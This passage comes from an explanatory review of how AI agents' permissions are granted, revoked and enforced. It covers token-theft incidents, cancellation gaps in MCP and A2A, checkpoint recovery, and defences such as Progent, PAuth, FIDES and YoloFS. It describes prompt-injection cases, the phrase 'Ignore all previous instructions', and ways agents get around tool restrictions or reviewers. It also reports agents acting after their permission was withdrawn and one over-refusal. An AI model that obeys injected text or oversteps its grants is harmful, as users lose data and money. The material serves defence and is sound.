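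Only six of the 21 research systems in their survey clearly let users change or revoke permissions later: IronCurtain, AC4A, IsolateGPT, MiniScope, Progent and GAAP. IsolateGPT and MiniScope allow changes only between sessions, so a user who notices a problem during a long run can't correct the permission until the run ends. Two other systems learn from users' decisions to allow or deny actions, but users can't prevent or undo this learning. Some of the systems may lack these controls only because they are unfinished prototypes, which researchers can test without a settings page.

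Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users change permissions over time. But Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's (2026) survey of 18 commercial web agents, which found deceptive or missing options for revoking access.

### The stolen Drift tokens

In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales and marketing, to take data from companies that had connected it to their accounts. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens for those accounts. According to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

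Google and its security company Mandiant published the original threat-intelligence report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes thefts from August 8 until at least August 18. The thieves exported large volumes of customer records, then searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and other credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

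On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The thieves could no longer use those tokens to get into Salesforce, but any password they had found in the records would still work until its owner changed it. On August 28, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

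The thieves used stolen tokens to get the access that customers had given Drift's owner, so they didn't need to mislead Drift's model. A grant therefore exposes a user to security failures at every company that stores its tokens, for as long as the grant lasts. Logging out of Salesforce would probably not have helped, because the tokens worked independently of any employee's browser. A company that had stopped using Drift but never disconnected it could have been just as exposed as an active customer.

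Narrow grants did help, because the thieves could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Short-lived access tokens would probably have helped less, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. Larsen and colleagues do not give the tokens' lifetimes, so we can't tell from this incident how much damage an earlier expiry would have prevented.

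### The EvilTokens campaign

EvilTokens, which appeared in February 2026, is a service that criminals pay to use for stealing Microsoft 365 tokens. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, gives the price as $1,500 plus $500 a month. Microsoft describes an attack that relies on a real login page:

1. The victim clicks a link in an email about something like an unpaid invoice.
2. The criminals' page obtains a device code from Microsoft. These codes are meant for signing in on devices such as printers and smart TVs.
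3. The victim enters the code on Microsoft's own website and completes any password or second-factor checks.
4. Microsoft issues the tokens to the criminals' server.

The code is valid for only 15 minutes, so the page generates it when the victim arrives. According to the security company Huntress, the resulting refresh token can last up to 90 days. Huntress found the campaign targeting more than 340 organisations in five countries. Criminals kept using such methods after defenders began blocking the first hosting company. In April, Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* recorded 113 successful malicious logins in 48 hours through another hosting company.

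Victims who discovered the theft could not always end it quickly. Microsoft found that standard session revocation often invalidates only refresh tokens, leaving access tokens usable for up to an hour. The criminals frequently used that hour, so Microsoft recommends temporarily disabling the account, even though this interrupts the victim's work.

Sources disagree about whether changing the password helps. Huntress reports that the stolen tokens remain valid after a password reset. Cisco Talos examined ARToken, a related criminal control panel, and concluded that its operators expect a reset to revoke ordinary refresh tokens. The panel therefore lets them convert a stolen token into a longer-lived credential that survives a reset. Microsoft saw criminals register a new device within 10 minutes of a breach to get such a credential. Huntress and Talos may be describing different kinds of token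 or reset. Either way, a victim should change the password, revoke the tokens and check for unfamiliar devices.

They should also check the mailbox's rules, because the criminals often created rules that redirected or hid messages. A mail server applies these rules itself, so a forwarding rule could keep sending out private mail after every stolen token had expired.

The criminals used AI to write tailored emails and find valuable messages, but the attack did not require any victim's agent to misbehave. The campaign shows how one mistaken approval can give criminals months of access when the grant is long-lived. It does not show how often criminals steal the tokens that people's agents use, but an agent's refresh token carries a similar risk if the provider lets anyone who holds it obtain new access tokens without the user's password.

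### Data the agent has already read

When a user revokes a token, the mail provider refuses future requests that use it. This doesn't affect copies that other companies hold, because the mail provider doesn't control their computers. If the receipts assistant read a clinic's bill in October, disconnecting it in December leaves the bill in its conversation history. The assistant might also have stored a note about the user's health in memory, and deleting the original email would not remove that note.

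An agent can collect a great deal of data before a user withdraws access. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account could take in all past transactions in under a second. The user could disconnect the account later, but he said there was "no taking back" data the agent had already seen.

The same Los Angeles Times report describes what users can delete from two personal agents launched in 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Both run on dedicated cloud computers, so a user can't remove everything by wiping their own device.

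| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Control over stored data | Users can delete message history and some other information | Users can ask OpenAI to show, correct or delete personal information |
| Stated limit | Meta says the information stays secure for each user, but warns that Muse can make mistakes | Turning off memory sharing with ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete information already received |
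| Variation by location | Not mentioned | Users' rights depend on where they live |

The report gives no retention period for either agent and does not mention automatic deletion when a user disconnects an account. The agents differ mostly in how a user gets data deleted. Muse has an option to delete message history, while OpenAI's process for personal information involves a request that may depend on local law. The report does not establish whether deletion in either case also covers backups, logs or notes derived from the original data, so a user would have to check the company's current terms.

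The agent's provider also can't delete information that other people have already received. Matt Robb, the seller whose address Muse disclosed, later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knew where he lived. If the receipts assistant had uploaded the tax return, the user would also have to ask the employer to delete it.

Veronica Rivera, a professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, who may never have agreed to it. They can't disconnect the agent and may not know it exists.

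The order in which a user withdraws access can matter. The receipts assistant's user should first disconnect it at the mail provider, log out of the expense site and remove the folder permission, so that it can't collect more data. They can then delete its conversations and memory. They should uninstall the app last, because it may contain the controls for deleting that data.

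## What keeps running after a crash or a cancelled task?

Disconnecting an account stops an agent from starting new work there, but work it has already handed off may continue. Suppose the user presses "stop" while the receipts assistant is filing a claim. The host ends the model's loop and the window closes. If the browser has already submitted the form, the employer's site will still process the claim.

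*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses the word *carrier* for anything that can preserve an agent's authority or pass it on. The user's travel assistant could leave several carriers behind when the user cancels a trip:

| Carrier | Example | Why closing the assistant doesn't end it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | An instruction to pay for a ticket tonight | The queue holds it until a worker collects it |
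| Scheduled job | A fare check every morning | A separate scheduler starts it |
| Sub-task | A hotel search by another company's agent | It runs on that company's computers |
| Reservation | A held seat that the airline will later charge for | The airline completes the purchase |
| Derived credential | A token issued to a sub-agent | It may outlast the token it came from |

### What each stop signal proves

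A host that shuts down an agent usually gets some sign that it worked. Each sign proves something fairly narrow:

| Signal | What it proves | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation reply | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | The work, or a sub-task it started, continues |
| Process exit | One program on one computer has stopped | Jobs and messages elsewhere go ahead |
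| Token revocation | The issuer has withdrawn one token | Derived tokens and jobs already accepted still work |

A program can also leave things behind on the computer it runs on, such as the Windows profiles mentioned earlier. Microsoft doesn't suggest that these gave an agent any further access, so this was probably a cleanup bug. But developers have to write code to remove what an agent created, as well as code to close it.

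### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate cancellation rules for ordinary requests and long-running tasks. MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), from the July revision, says a server should stop work on a cancelled ordinary request, but may ignore the notice if the work has already finished or can't be cancelled. When host and server communicate over the web, the server must treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, so a host crash also cancels the host's ordinary requests.

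Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, is designed to let tasks survive a dropped connection. It requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work, so a task can stay "working" after the acknowledgement and eventually finish as "completed". The host may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A host that did so could not tell its user whether the work had stopped.

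The earlier rule was more misleading. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, the receiver had to change the task's status to "cancelled" but only "should attempt" to stop it. A user could therefore see "cancelled" beside a task that was still running.

The July revision also made it harder to find a lost task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that the revision removed the method for listing tasks. A host can now check or cancel a task only if it has the task's ID, so the extension advises hosts to save these IDs where they will survive a crash.

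A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that agents use to hand work to one another, also doesn't guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. According to the documentation for one A2A client, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) compared stop controls and found no command in A2A 1.0 for cancelling everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. A client should expect no more updates after a supported cancellation, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for A2A cancellation, but the lack of updates doesn't prove that all activity has stopped.

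These rules are weak partly because a remote service may have passed the point where it can stop. A copy of the A2A specification also includes a principle of "opaque execution", which lets agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. The travel assistant may not know which other agents or jobs are working on its hotel search, so it can't cancel them itself.

### Late actions in six frameworks

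*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs contained no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

In every framework, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the program that cancelled it had seen the cancellation take effect. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which Python can't forcibly interrupt. Three of them stopped the same action cleanly when the tool used interruptible code. The JavaScript version of LangGraph didn't stop it even when the code was interruptible. A user who presses "stop" can't tell which kind of tool is running.

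Timeouts varied more. Both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework could still carry out an action after a timeout was reported, although two of them had no built-in deadline, so Khan had to add one. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished. The OpenAI kit did not allow its timeout to be attached to a tool it couldn't interrupt, so the developer learns about the problem before anyone relies on the timeout.

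These tests show that late actions are possible but don't measure how often they happen. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its user cancelled it or it timed out.

### A worker shared by two grants

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* opens with an example in which all three stop signals arrive and the action still happens. Suppose the travel assistant works under grant A and the receipts assistant under grant B, and both use the same worker to fill in web forms. The travel assistant reserves a seat and queues a message telling the worker to pay for it tonight. The user then cancels the trip. The host receives a successful cancellation reply, revokes the travel assistant's token and detects that its process has exited. That evening, the worker collects the message and pays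 for the seat.

Shutting down the worker would stop the purchase, but it would also stop the expense claims, which the user still wants. Leaving it running is no better if the software doesn't record which grant each job relies on, because the worker might use its valid access under grant B to finish a job that only grant A had authorised.

The paper's solution is to retire grant A while letting work under B continue. It has five steps:

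1. **Retire the old grant.** A permanent record marks the current version of A as retired. From then on, nobody can use it to issue new permissions or widen existing ones. Jobs that already have permission can still run.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Each job's record lists the sets of grants that would be sufficient and the set it actually uses. A job that could use either {A} or {B} may switch to B, but only through a fresh authorisation for the same remaining work. A job that needs {A, B} together has to stop.
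3. **Place a barrier at each service.** Once its barrier is in place, a service refuses any new action under the retired grant. It issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted earlier.
4. **Account for work in transit.** Every job passed from one service to another has a unique ID. The software matches each one sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
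5. **Report the result.** The possible answers are stopped, not stopped and unknown. Known unfinished work means "not stopped", and missing evidence means "unknown". Waiting longer never turns either answer into "stopped".

The barrier does what a revoked token often can't, because it applies where the action takes effect. Let *b* be the moment a service installs its barrier. For every action *k* that the service accepts under the retired grant, the protocol requires

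*k* < *b*.

The comparison uses the service's own log, so the services don't need perfectly synchronised clocks.

Step 4 prevents a mistake that checking each service separately would miss. An airline's outgoing queue might be empty because it has just sent a message, while the payment company's incoming queue is empty because the message hasn't arrived. Both can truthfully report that they have no work left. If T is the set of IDs for jobs sent under A before its retirement, the software needs

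IDs sent = T = IDs accounted for.

Counting messages wouldn't be enough, because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out.

"Stopped" here means only that the retired grant can't authorise another action at the services covered. Stopping doesn't undo a ticket purchase that the airline accepted before its barrier, and the shared worker can keep filing expense claims.

### Which partial shutdowns failed

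The paper's test suite has 17 cases, and all 17 produced the expected outcome. A separately written checker agreed on all of them and rejected 44 out of 44 records that the test software had deliberately falsified. The most useful cases scheduled an action before the shutdown began, then tried to carry it out after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation:

| Shutdown | Runs | What happened to the late action |
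|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Went ahead |
| Cancellation and retirement of the grant | 1 | Went ahead |
| Cancellation, retirement and a barrier | 2 | Refused |

The barrier was the deciding factor, and it also held in one run that restarted the record-keeping software and in another where a process had loaded its records before the grant was retired. In other cases, the result was "unknown" when a service supplied no evidence and "not stopped" when a job or message was still open.

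This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but weak evidence that the protocol would work between real companies. The tests ran on one computer, used harmless records in place of real actions, and didn't involve an actual MCP server, A2A agent or login provider.

The safety proof also relies on nine assumptions, including that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a barrier, and that the records survive a crash. Someone who forgot to list the morning fare check could get a report of "stopped" while it was still running.

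If a service offers no evidence that it has stopped, no software can certify that it has. Suppose two airlines return identical answers to every question the host can ask, but one has discarded the reservation and the other will charge for it at midnight. Any rule that reports "stopped" for the first must also report it for the second, which would be wrong, so the only safe report for either is "unknown".

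An airline could fix this by providing a reliable status page, a barrier or a firm expiry time. If it guaranteed that unpaid reservations expire after 24 hours, the host could wait that long and then count the reservation as closed. Few consumer services are likely to offer a barrier to someone else's agent, so the receipts assistant's user would probably often get "unknown" as the answer.

### Half-finished work and repeated actions

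After a crash, the agent usually has to continue the task without knowing how far it got. If the receipts assistant crashes after saving three of five files, a fresh run might save all five again under new names and claim three expenses twice. A crash just after the browser presses "submit" is worse, because the saved conversation may not show that the claim went through.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts two responses to this uncertainty. An agent can retry blindly, which can create a duplicate, or it can reconcile, which means first checking with the service what happened. The receipts assistant should look for the claim on the expense site before submitting anything, and leave the matter unresolved if it can't tell whether the claim went through.

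*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often agents handle half-finished work badly. The agents wrote code to use simulated everyday apps, and sometimes the code failed after making only some of its changes. The researchers sampled 200 possible cases across ten models, confirmed 145 partial failures and could judge the outcome of 143. In 30 of these, the agent's attempt to recover caused harm that remained at the end. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%.

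Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule for detecting repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. The failures came from the agents' own code, not from crashes, but a restarted agent also has to work out which changes it has already made.

Programmers often prevent duplicates by giving each request an ID, so that the service can recognise a repeat. This fails if a language model writes a new ID when it retries. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The transfer succeeds, the agent crashes, and the framework restores a saved copy of the run (a checkpoint) from just before the transfer. The model then tries again with a different ID, and the bank accepts it as a second payment. Bob could cause this deliberately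 if he controlled one of the agent's tools and made it crash at the right moment. The host should create the ID and save it before sending the request, so that the model can't change it on a retry.

Some frameworks repeat work by design. When Khan resumed a LangGraph run after an approval, it restarted the current step from the beginning and repeated an action it had already completed there. Three other frameworks kept the completed work and did not repeat it. Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, also avoided the repeat by reusing saved results, but it still allowed late actions after some cancellations and timeouts. A developer who adopts Temporal to survive crashes would still need a barrier to block those late actions.

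Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse what has happened elsewhere. Even if the software can undo its file changes, the money stays with Bob.

### Whether to reload old approvals

A checkpoint may contain permissions that the user has since withdrawn. Suppose the receipts assistant saves its state on Monday, the user withdraws permission to submit claims on Tuesday, and the assistant crashes on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's copy could bring the permission back. *ACRFence* calls this *authority resurrection* and cites a report that single-use tokens reappeared in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing credentials, after someone restored a snapshot.

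Restoring a checkpoint can also leave an agent with records that don't match its files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that scans a code repository and removes something malicious. If recovery brings back the files from before the clean-up but keeps the agent's later record that the scan is finished, the agent may release the malicious version as safe, even if nobody has tampered with the checkpoint.

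After a crash, it is better to look up the current grants, stored outside the checkpoint, than to ask the user to approve everything again. Repeated approval would be safe, but it would tire the user and stall unattended jobs. The assistant can reload its notes about what the user approved, which it may need to finish the job, but those notes alone shouldn't authorise anything. Withdrawals and refusals should also be stored outside the checkpoint, or a restart could erase them.

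### Checking permission at the moment of effect

Looking up the grants at restart still leaves time for them to change before the next action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro argues that the service making a change should check the approval and make the change in a single indivisible operation.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product went ahead anyway. In one of those five, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the rules. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are across products.

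LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, pauses for a person's approval but doesn't recheck that approval when the tool runs. Santos-Grueiro ran 25 tests in which the relevant facts were due to change between approval and execution, and 23 got far enough for the change to happen. LangChain carried out all 28 resulting unauthorised writes. An added check blocked all 28 in matching runs. A better model wouldn't have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the action.

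Ordinary performance tests can miss changes that an agent makes after permission has been withdrawn. On three customer service tasks from an existing benchmark, four of the five models made changes after the customer's permission had been withdrawn and still received full marks, because the scorer compared only the final database with the expected one.

The check has to find one approval that meets every condition. Suppose the user approves a claim for $180, and a late receipt raises the total to $240. The user approves the new total, then withdraws that second approval. A careless check could find that the $180 approval is still live and that the $240 approval matches the current total, and file the claim by combining the two. If J is an approval and *c* a condition, the safe rule is

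∃J ∀*c*: J satisfies *c*.

The careless rule reverses the order, ∀*c* ∃J, so each condition can rely on a different approval.

Refusing an action doesn't have to end the task. In one set of tests, coding agents lost permission to publish to a live system but had separate permission to publish to a test system. Without a check on the approval, the three strongest models published to the live system in all 12 runs. When the check was added, they never published to the live system and used the test system instead in 11 of 12 runs.

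Strict checks can also reject work the user would have wanted. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 workers' approvals out of date. This would rarely affect an assistant that files one claim a week, but it could matter for a company with many agents editing the same documents.

For the receipts assistant, the main obstacle is that the employer's expense site has no record of the user's approvals. The host can check them just before the browser presses "submit", but that isn't quite as reliable as a check by the site itself. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a last check by the agent's own software caught approvals that had already been withdrawn but missed those withdrawn between the check and the change.

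## Which safeguards enforce the limits, and what do they cost?

A user can tell the receipts assistant never to upload anything except receipts, and the model will usually comply. An enforcement point is more dependable because it blocks a forbidden upload even when the model ignores the instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow the user's explicit instructions. In half of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text when the software shortened a long conversation, so a more obedient model wouldn't have fixed the problem.

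Enforcement points also fail, often because they cover only some of the ways to get the same result. In 77 of the reports, an agent could use the command line to get around a restriction on another tool, for example by running `cat` to print a file that the file-reading tool had refused to open.

The fake invoice from earlier shows how four kinds of enforcement differ. Suppose the host gives the model an upload tool, and the invoice's hidden line leads the model to request this call:

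`upload(file = "Documents/tax-return.pdf", to = "expense site")`

The user is allowed to open the file, and the expense site is a legitimate destination, so to stop the call, the software has to detect that this file shouldn't go to this site.

### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement point that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the model so that it can continue with the rest of the task.

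In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. For the receipts assistant, those rules might allow only uploads from the Receipts folder to the expense site. The tax return is elsewhere in Documents, so Progent would block its upload.

The agent may need new permissions as it learns more, so the model can propose changes to the rules. By then it may have read hostile text, so a separate program called a solver checks each proposal. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ the proposed rules. Progent applies the change automatically only if

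A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Limiting uploads to five named receipts would pass this test. Adding the tax return would fail because it allows one new call, even if the same proposal removed a hundred other permissions. Depending on the settings, Progent then rejects the change, asks a person or approves it automatically.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of simulated attacks mentioned earlier. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell sharply:

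| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from writing rules before the agent read anything hostile. The last row assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, which many people in the approval studies lacked. But only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would get fewer requests and be less likely to tire of them.

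Newer models gain less in absolute terms because they already resist more attacks without added safeguards. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Zhou and Zhang also recommend measuring which unauthorised actions remain possible, since a low attack success rate shows only what the agent did in the test.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. For example, if the assistant saves the fake invoice in the Receipts folder, the rules allow the assistant to claim the money. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to its user. It can't yet control clicks on a screen, so it wouldn't work with the assistant's browser.

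*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on error-prone, manually written rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to relax them. The second objection seems to apply to an earlier version of Progent, since the solver prevents an update from relaxing the rules silently. The solver doesn't help if the initial rules are too broad or a person approves a bad change.

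### PAuth: permission from the task itself

PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth*, moves the check to the service that carries out the action. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Chase's own language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which transfer Chase should expect.
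3. The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the record. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 > 1,000 and 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If the agent tried to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase would ask the user first. Each service's model therefore translates the user's request into a policy for that service.

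A request to "file this week's receipts" is harder to translate because someone has to decide which messages are receipts. PAuth treats this judgement as unpredictable, so the expense site would ask the user about the real receipts as well as the tax return. The assistant could avoid these questions by finding the receipts first and asking the user to sign a request that names the five files. A misled assistant might add the tax return, so the user would still have to read the list.

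PAuth ran all 100 legitimate tasks without asking for the user's approval, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 29 tasks needed approval. In both versions, PAuth held all 634 unauthorised calls for approval, so the user could still allow them.

Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation. Every service also sees the full text of the request, which could reveal private details to an employer or a shop. PAuth relies on each service to report its own data truthfully, and it doesn't prevent a balance from changing between the check and the payment. A company could run PAuth in a proxy for websites that don't support it, but users would then have to trust the proxy.

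### FIDES: tracking where data came from and where it may go

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the stricter restrictions. For items *a* and *b*,

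readers(*a* and *b* together) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*).

If the user and the employer may read a receipt, but only the user may read the tax return, only the user may read a document that combines the two. FIDES would block the upload because the employer isn't among the tax return's permitted readers. It could also block the upload because a stranger's email had influenced it.

FIDES can apply the second rule without blocking every legitimate claim because it hides untrusted text from the main model. FIDES stores an email under a variable name, and a separate model with no tools can extract specific items from it, such as a date or an amount. The email's hidden instruction therefore never reaches the model that chooses the files.

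A separated model can still extract the wrong amount from a misleading invoice. FIDES also relies on correct labels and accurate tool descriptions, so a malicious tool provider could undermine it. Developers usually set the labels and policies for a whole product. According to Michael and Roesner, Prudentia, a later system, builds on FIDES to give users some influence over them.

FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when given suitable policies. With enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Its extra components reduced task completion by 6.3% when enforcement was off.

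A later test found a much higher cost. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a different enforcement system, FORGE, to apply FIDES's policy and a policy of its own that also tracks where data came from. AgentDojo's built-in defence was on throughout:

| Added policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
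| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE applied FIDES's policy but did not run the full FIDES agent, so its test may not have captured the benefit of hiding untrusted text. If so, the two results are compatible and suggest that labels are practical only when the agent can work without reading everything directly.

CaMeL, a related design, makes the model write a program for the whole task before it sees any tool's output. The model therefore needs extra descriptions of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks, although developers have to write them only once for each set of tools.

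### Automatic reviewers: a model judges each action

An automatic reviewer can compare a proposed upload of a tax return with the request to file receipts and conclude that the two don't match, even without a rule about tax returns. It might also notice a clinic bill that the assistant had saved in the Receipts folder. A rule based on folders would allow that upload. The product's developer usually writes the reviewer's instructions, and users often have little control over them.

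The disadvantage is that the reviewer is another model, which may be inconsistent or misled. If it also reads the fake invoice, a sentence claiming that the finance department requires a tax return might mislead it too. Michael and Roesner warn that such reviewers are vulnerable to attackers who adapt their wording to get past them.

Repeated attempts make even a small error rate matter. Suppose a reviewer misses one attack in ten, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. The probability that at least one of ten attempts gets through is

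1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Real attempts aren't independent, but a fixed rule would give the same answer on all ten. Anthropic's reviewer caught planted commands far better than human testers did, though it missed 17% of the real cases in which Claude had gone too far. It is therefore a good replacement for approval prompts that users click through by reflex, but too weak to be the only defence against a determined attacker.

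Reviewers and similar checks can also block legitimate work. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. One refusal doesn't show how often this happens. Shi and colleagues found high rates of both false alarms and missed attacks in three programs that scan incoming text for prompt injections. A reviewer that judges actions does a different job, so those error rates don't apply to it.

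### YoloFS: reversing changes to files

Some damage is easier to undo than to predict. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Suppose the receipts assistant runs a script to tidy file names, and the script also deletes last year's receipts. With YoloFS, the assistant sees the folder with these changes made, but the real files are untouched.

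YoloFS does this by keeping a map from each file name to the original file, a changed copy or nothing. Deleting a receipt changes its entry to "nothing", and renaming one points the new name at the old file. YoloFS also logs every change and by default takes a snapshot after each command. To undo a command, it rebuilds the map from the relevant part of the log.

After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. When it finishes, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

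Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with 11 ordinary-looking commands that secretly caused damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still have rejected the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot than in a large project.

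They also ran 112 routine file tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS read and wrote files at nearly the same speed as the ordinary filesystem. In a larger programming job, it took an extra 3.5 seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end. A program answered the prompts in place of real users, so the tests don't show whether a person would notice one bad deletion in a long list of changes.

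YoloFS can discard a file change because nothing outside its holding area has received it. Sent mail and payments can't be undone this way because their effects happen on computers the user doesn't control. The recipient can read or copy an email once it arrives, and recovering a completed payment usually requires the cooperation of a bank or the recipient. An outbox that delays messages for ten minutes would let the user cancel them only during that time.

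Reading a secret can't be undone either, so YoloFS can ask before an agent opens a file such as the tax return.

### What the survey found about enforcement

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 research systems they reviewed: little work for users, policies with a formal basis, and fixed checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Twelve systems reduced the work of writing policies, 11 used formal rules and 12 used fixed checks. Every system had at least one of these qualities, but none fully combined all three.

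Fixed checks need precise rules, which most users can't write and won't want to. Of the 12 systems that reduced users' work, five also used fixed checks and two used formal rules, but none used both. AC4A and Prudentia came close, but AC4A lacked a complete formal definition of its permissions, and Prudentia relied on users to make many of the decisions.

Michael and Roesner's survey may understate Progent's progress. It cites a version from August 2025 and classifies Progent as a system in which users write structured rules. In the current version, a model writes the rules and a solver checks each change. The user still has to judge changes that expand what the agent may do, and no solver can check whether the first rules match what the user meant.

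None of the 21 systems had formally verified enforcement code, meaning code mathematically proved to do what its policy requires. The papers on FORGE and another system, f-secure, formally analyse the systems' designs but not the programs that implement them. An error in such a program could allow a forbidden upload even if the policy was perfect. Michael and Roesner argue that verification would be worthwhile because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent, so proving it correct could protect the user even if the much larger model misbehaves.

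### Smarter decisions or less capability

Companies that deploy many agents can invest in better decisions about which actions to allow, or they can give each agent less access. Google's Beyond Zero focuses on the first approach. According to InfoQ (2026), it checks individual actions by people and agents, using both fixed policies and risk-based controls. It automatically gathers information about the user, action and data, and can investigate suspicious activity or require further verification. Google reports that early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse.

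Cloudflare argues for first reducing what an agent can do. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes giving each task a maximum level of access that can shrink but never grow while the agent works. Cloudflare sells network security and access-control products, so it benefits commercially if companies adopt this approach.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and sends a summary to the finance team. The agent starts with permission to contact the processor's support desk. When it requests the confidential report, the software removes that permission and releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If the agent later tries to follow a hidden instruction in a ledger to send the account history to support, the host blocks the call, and the network separately blocks any direct connection.

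PORTICO also removes access during a task, but when a step is complete. Silverlock's design removes it when the agent reads sensitive data, and even a person cannot restore it within the same task. Anyone who then wants the agent to contact support has to authorise a new task.

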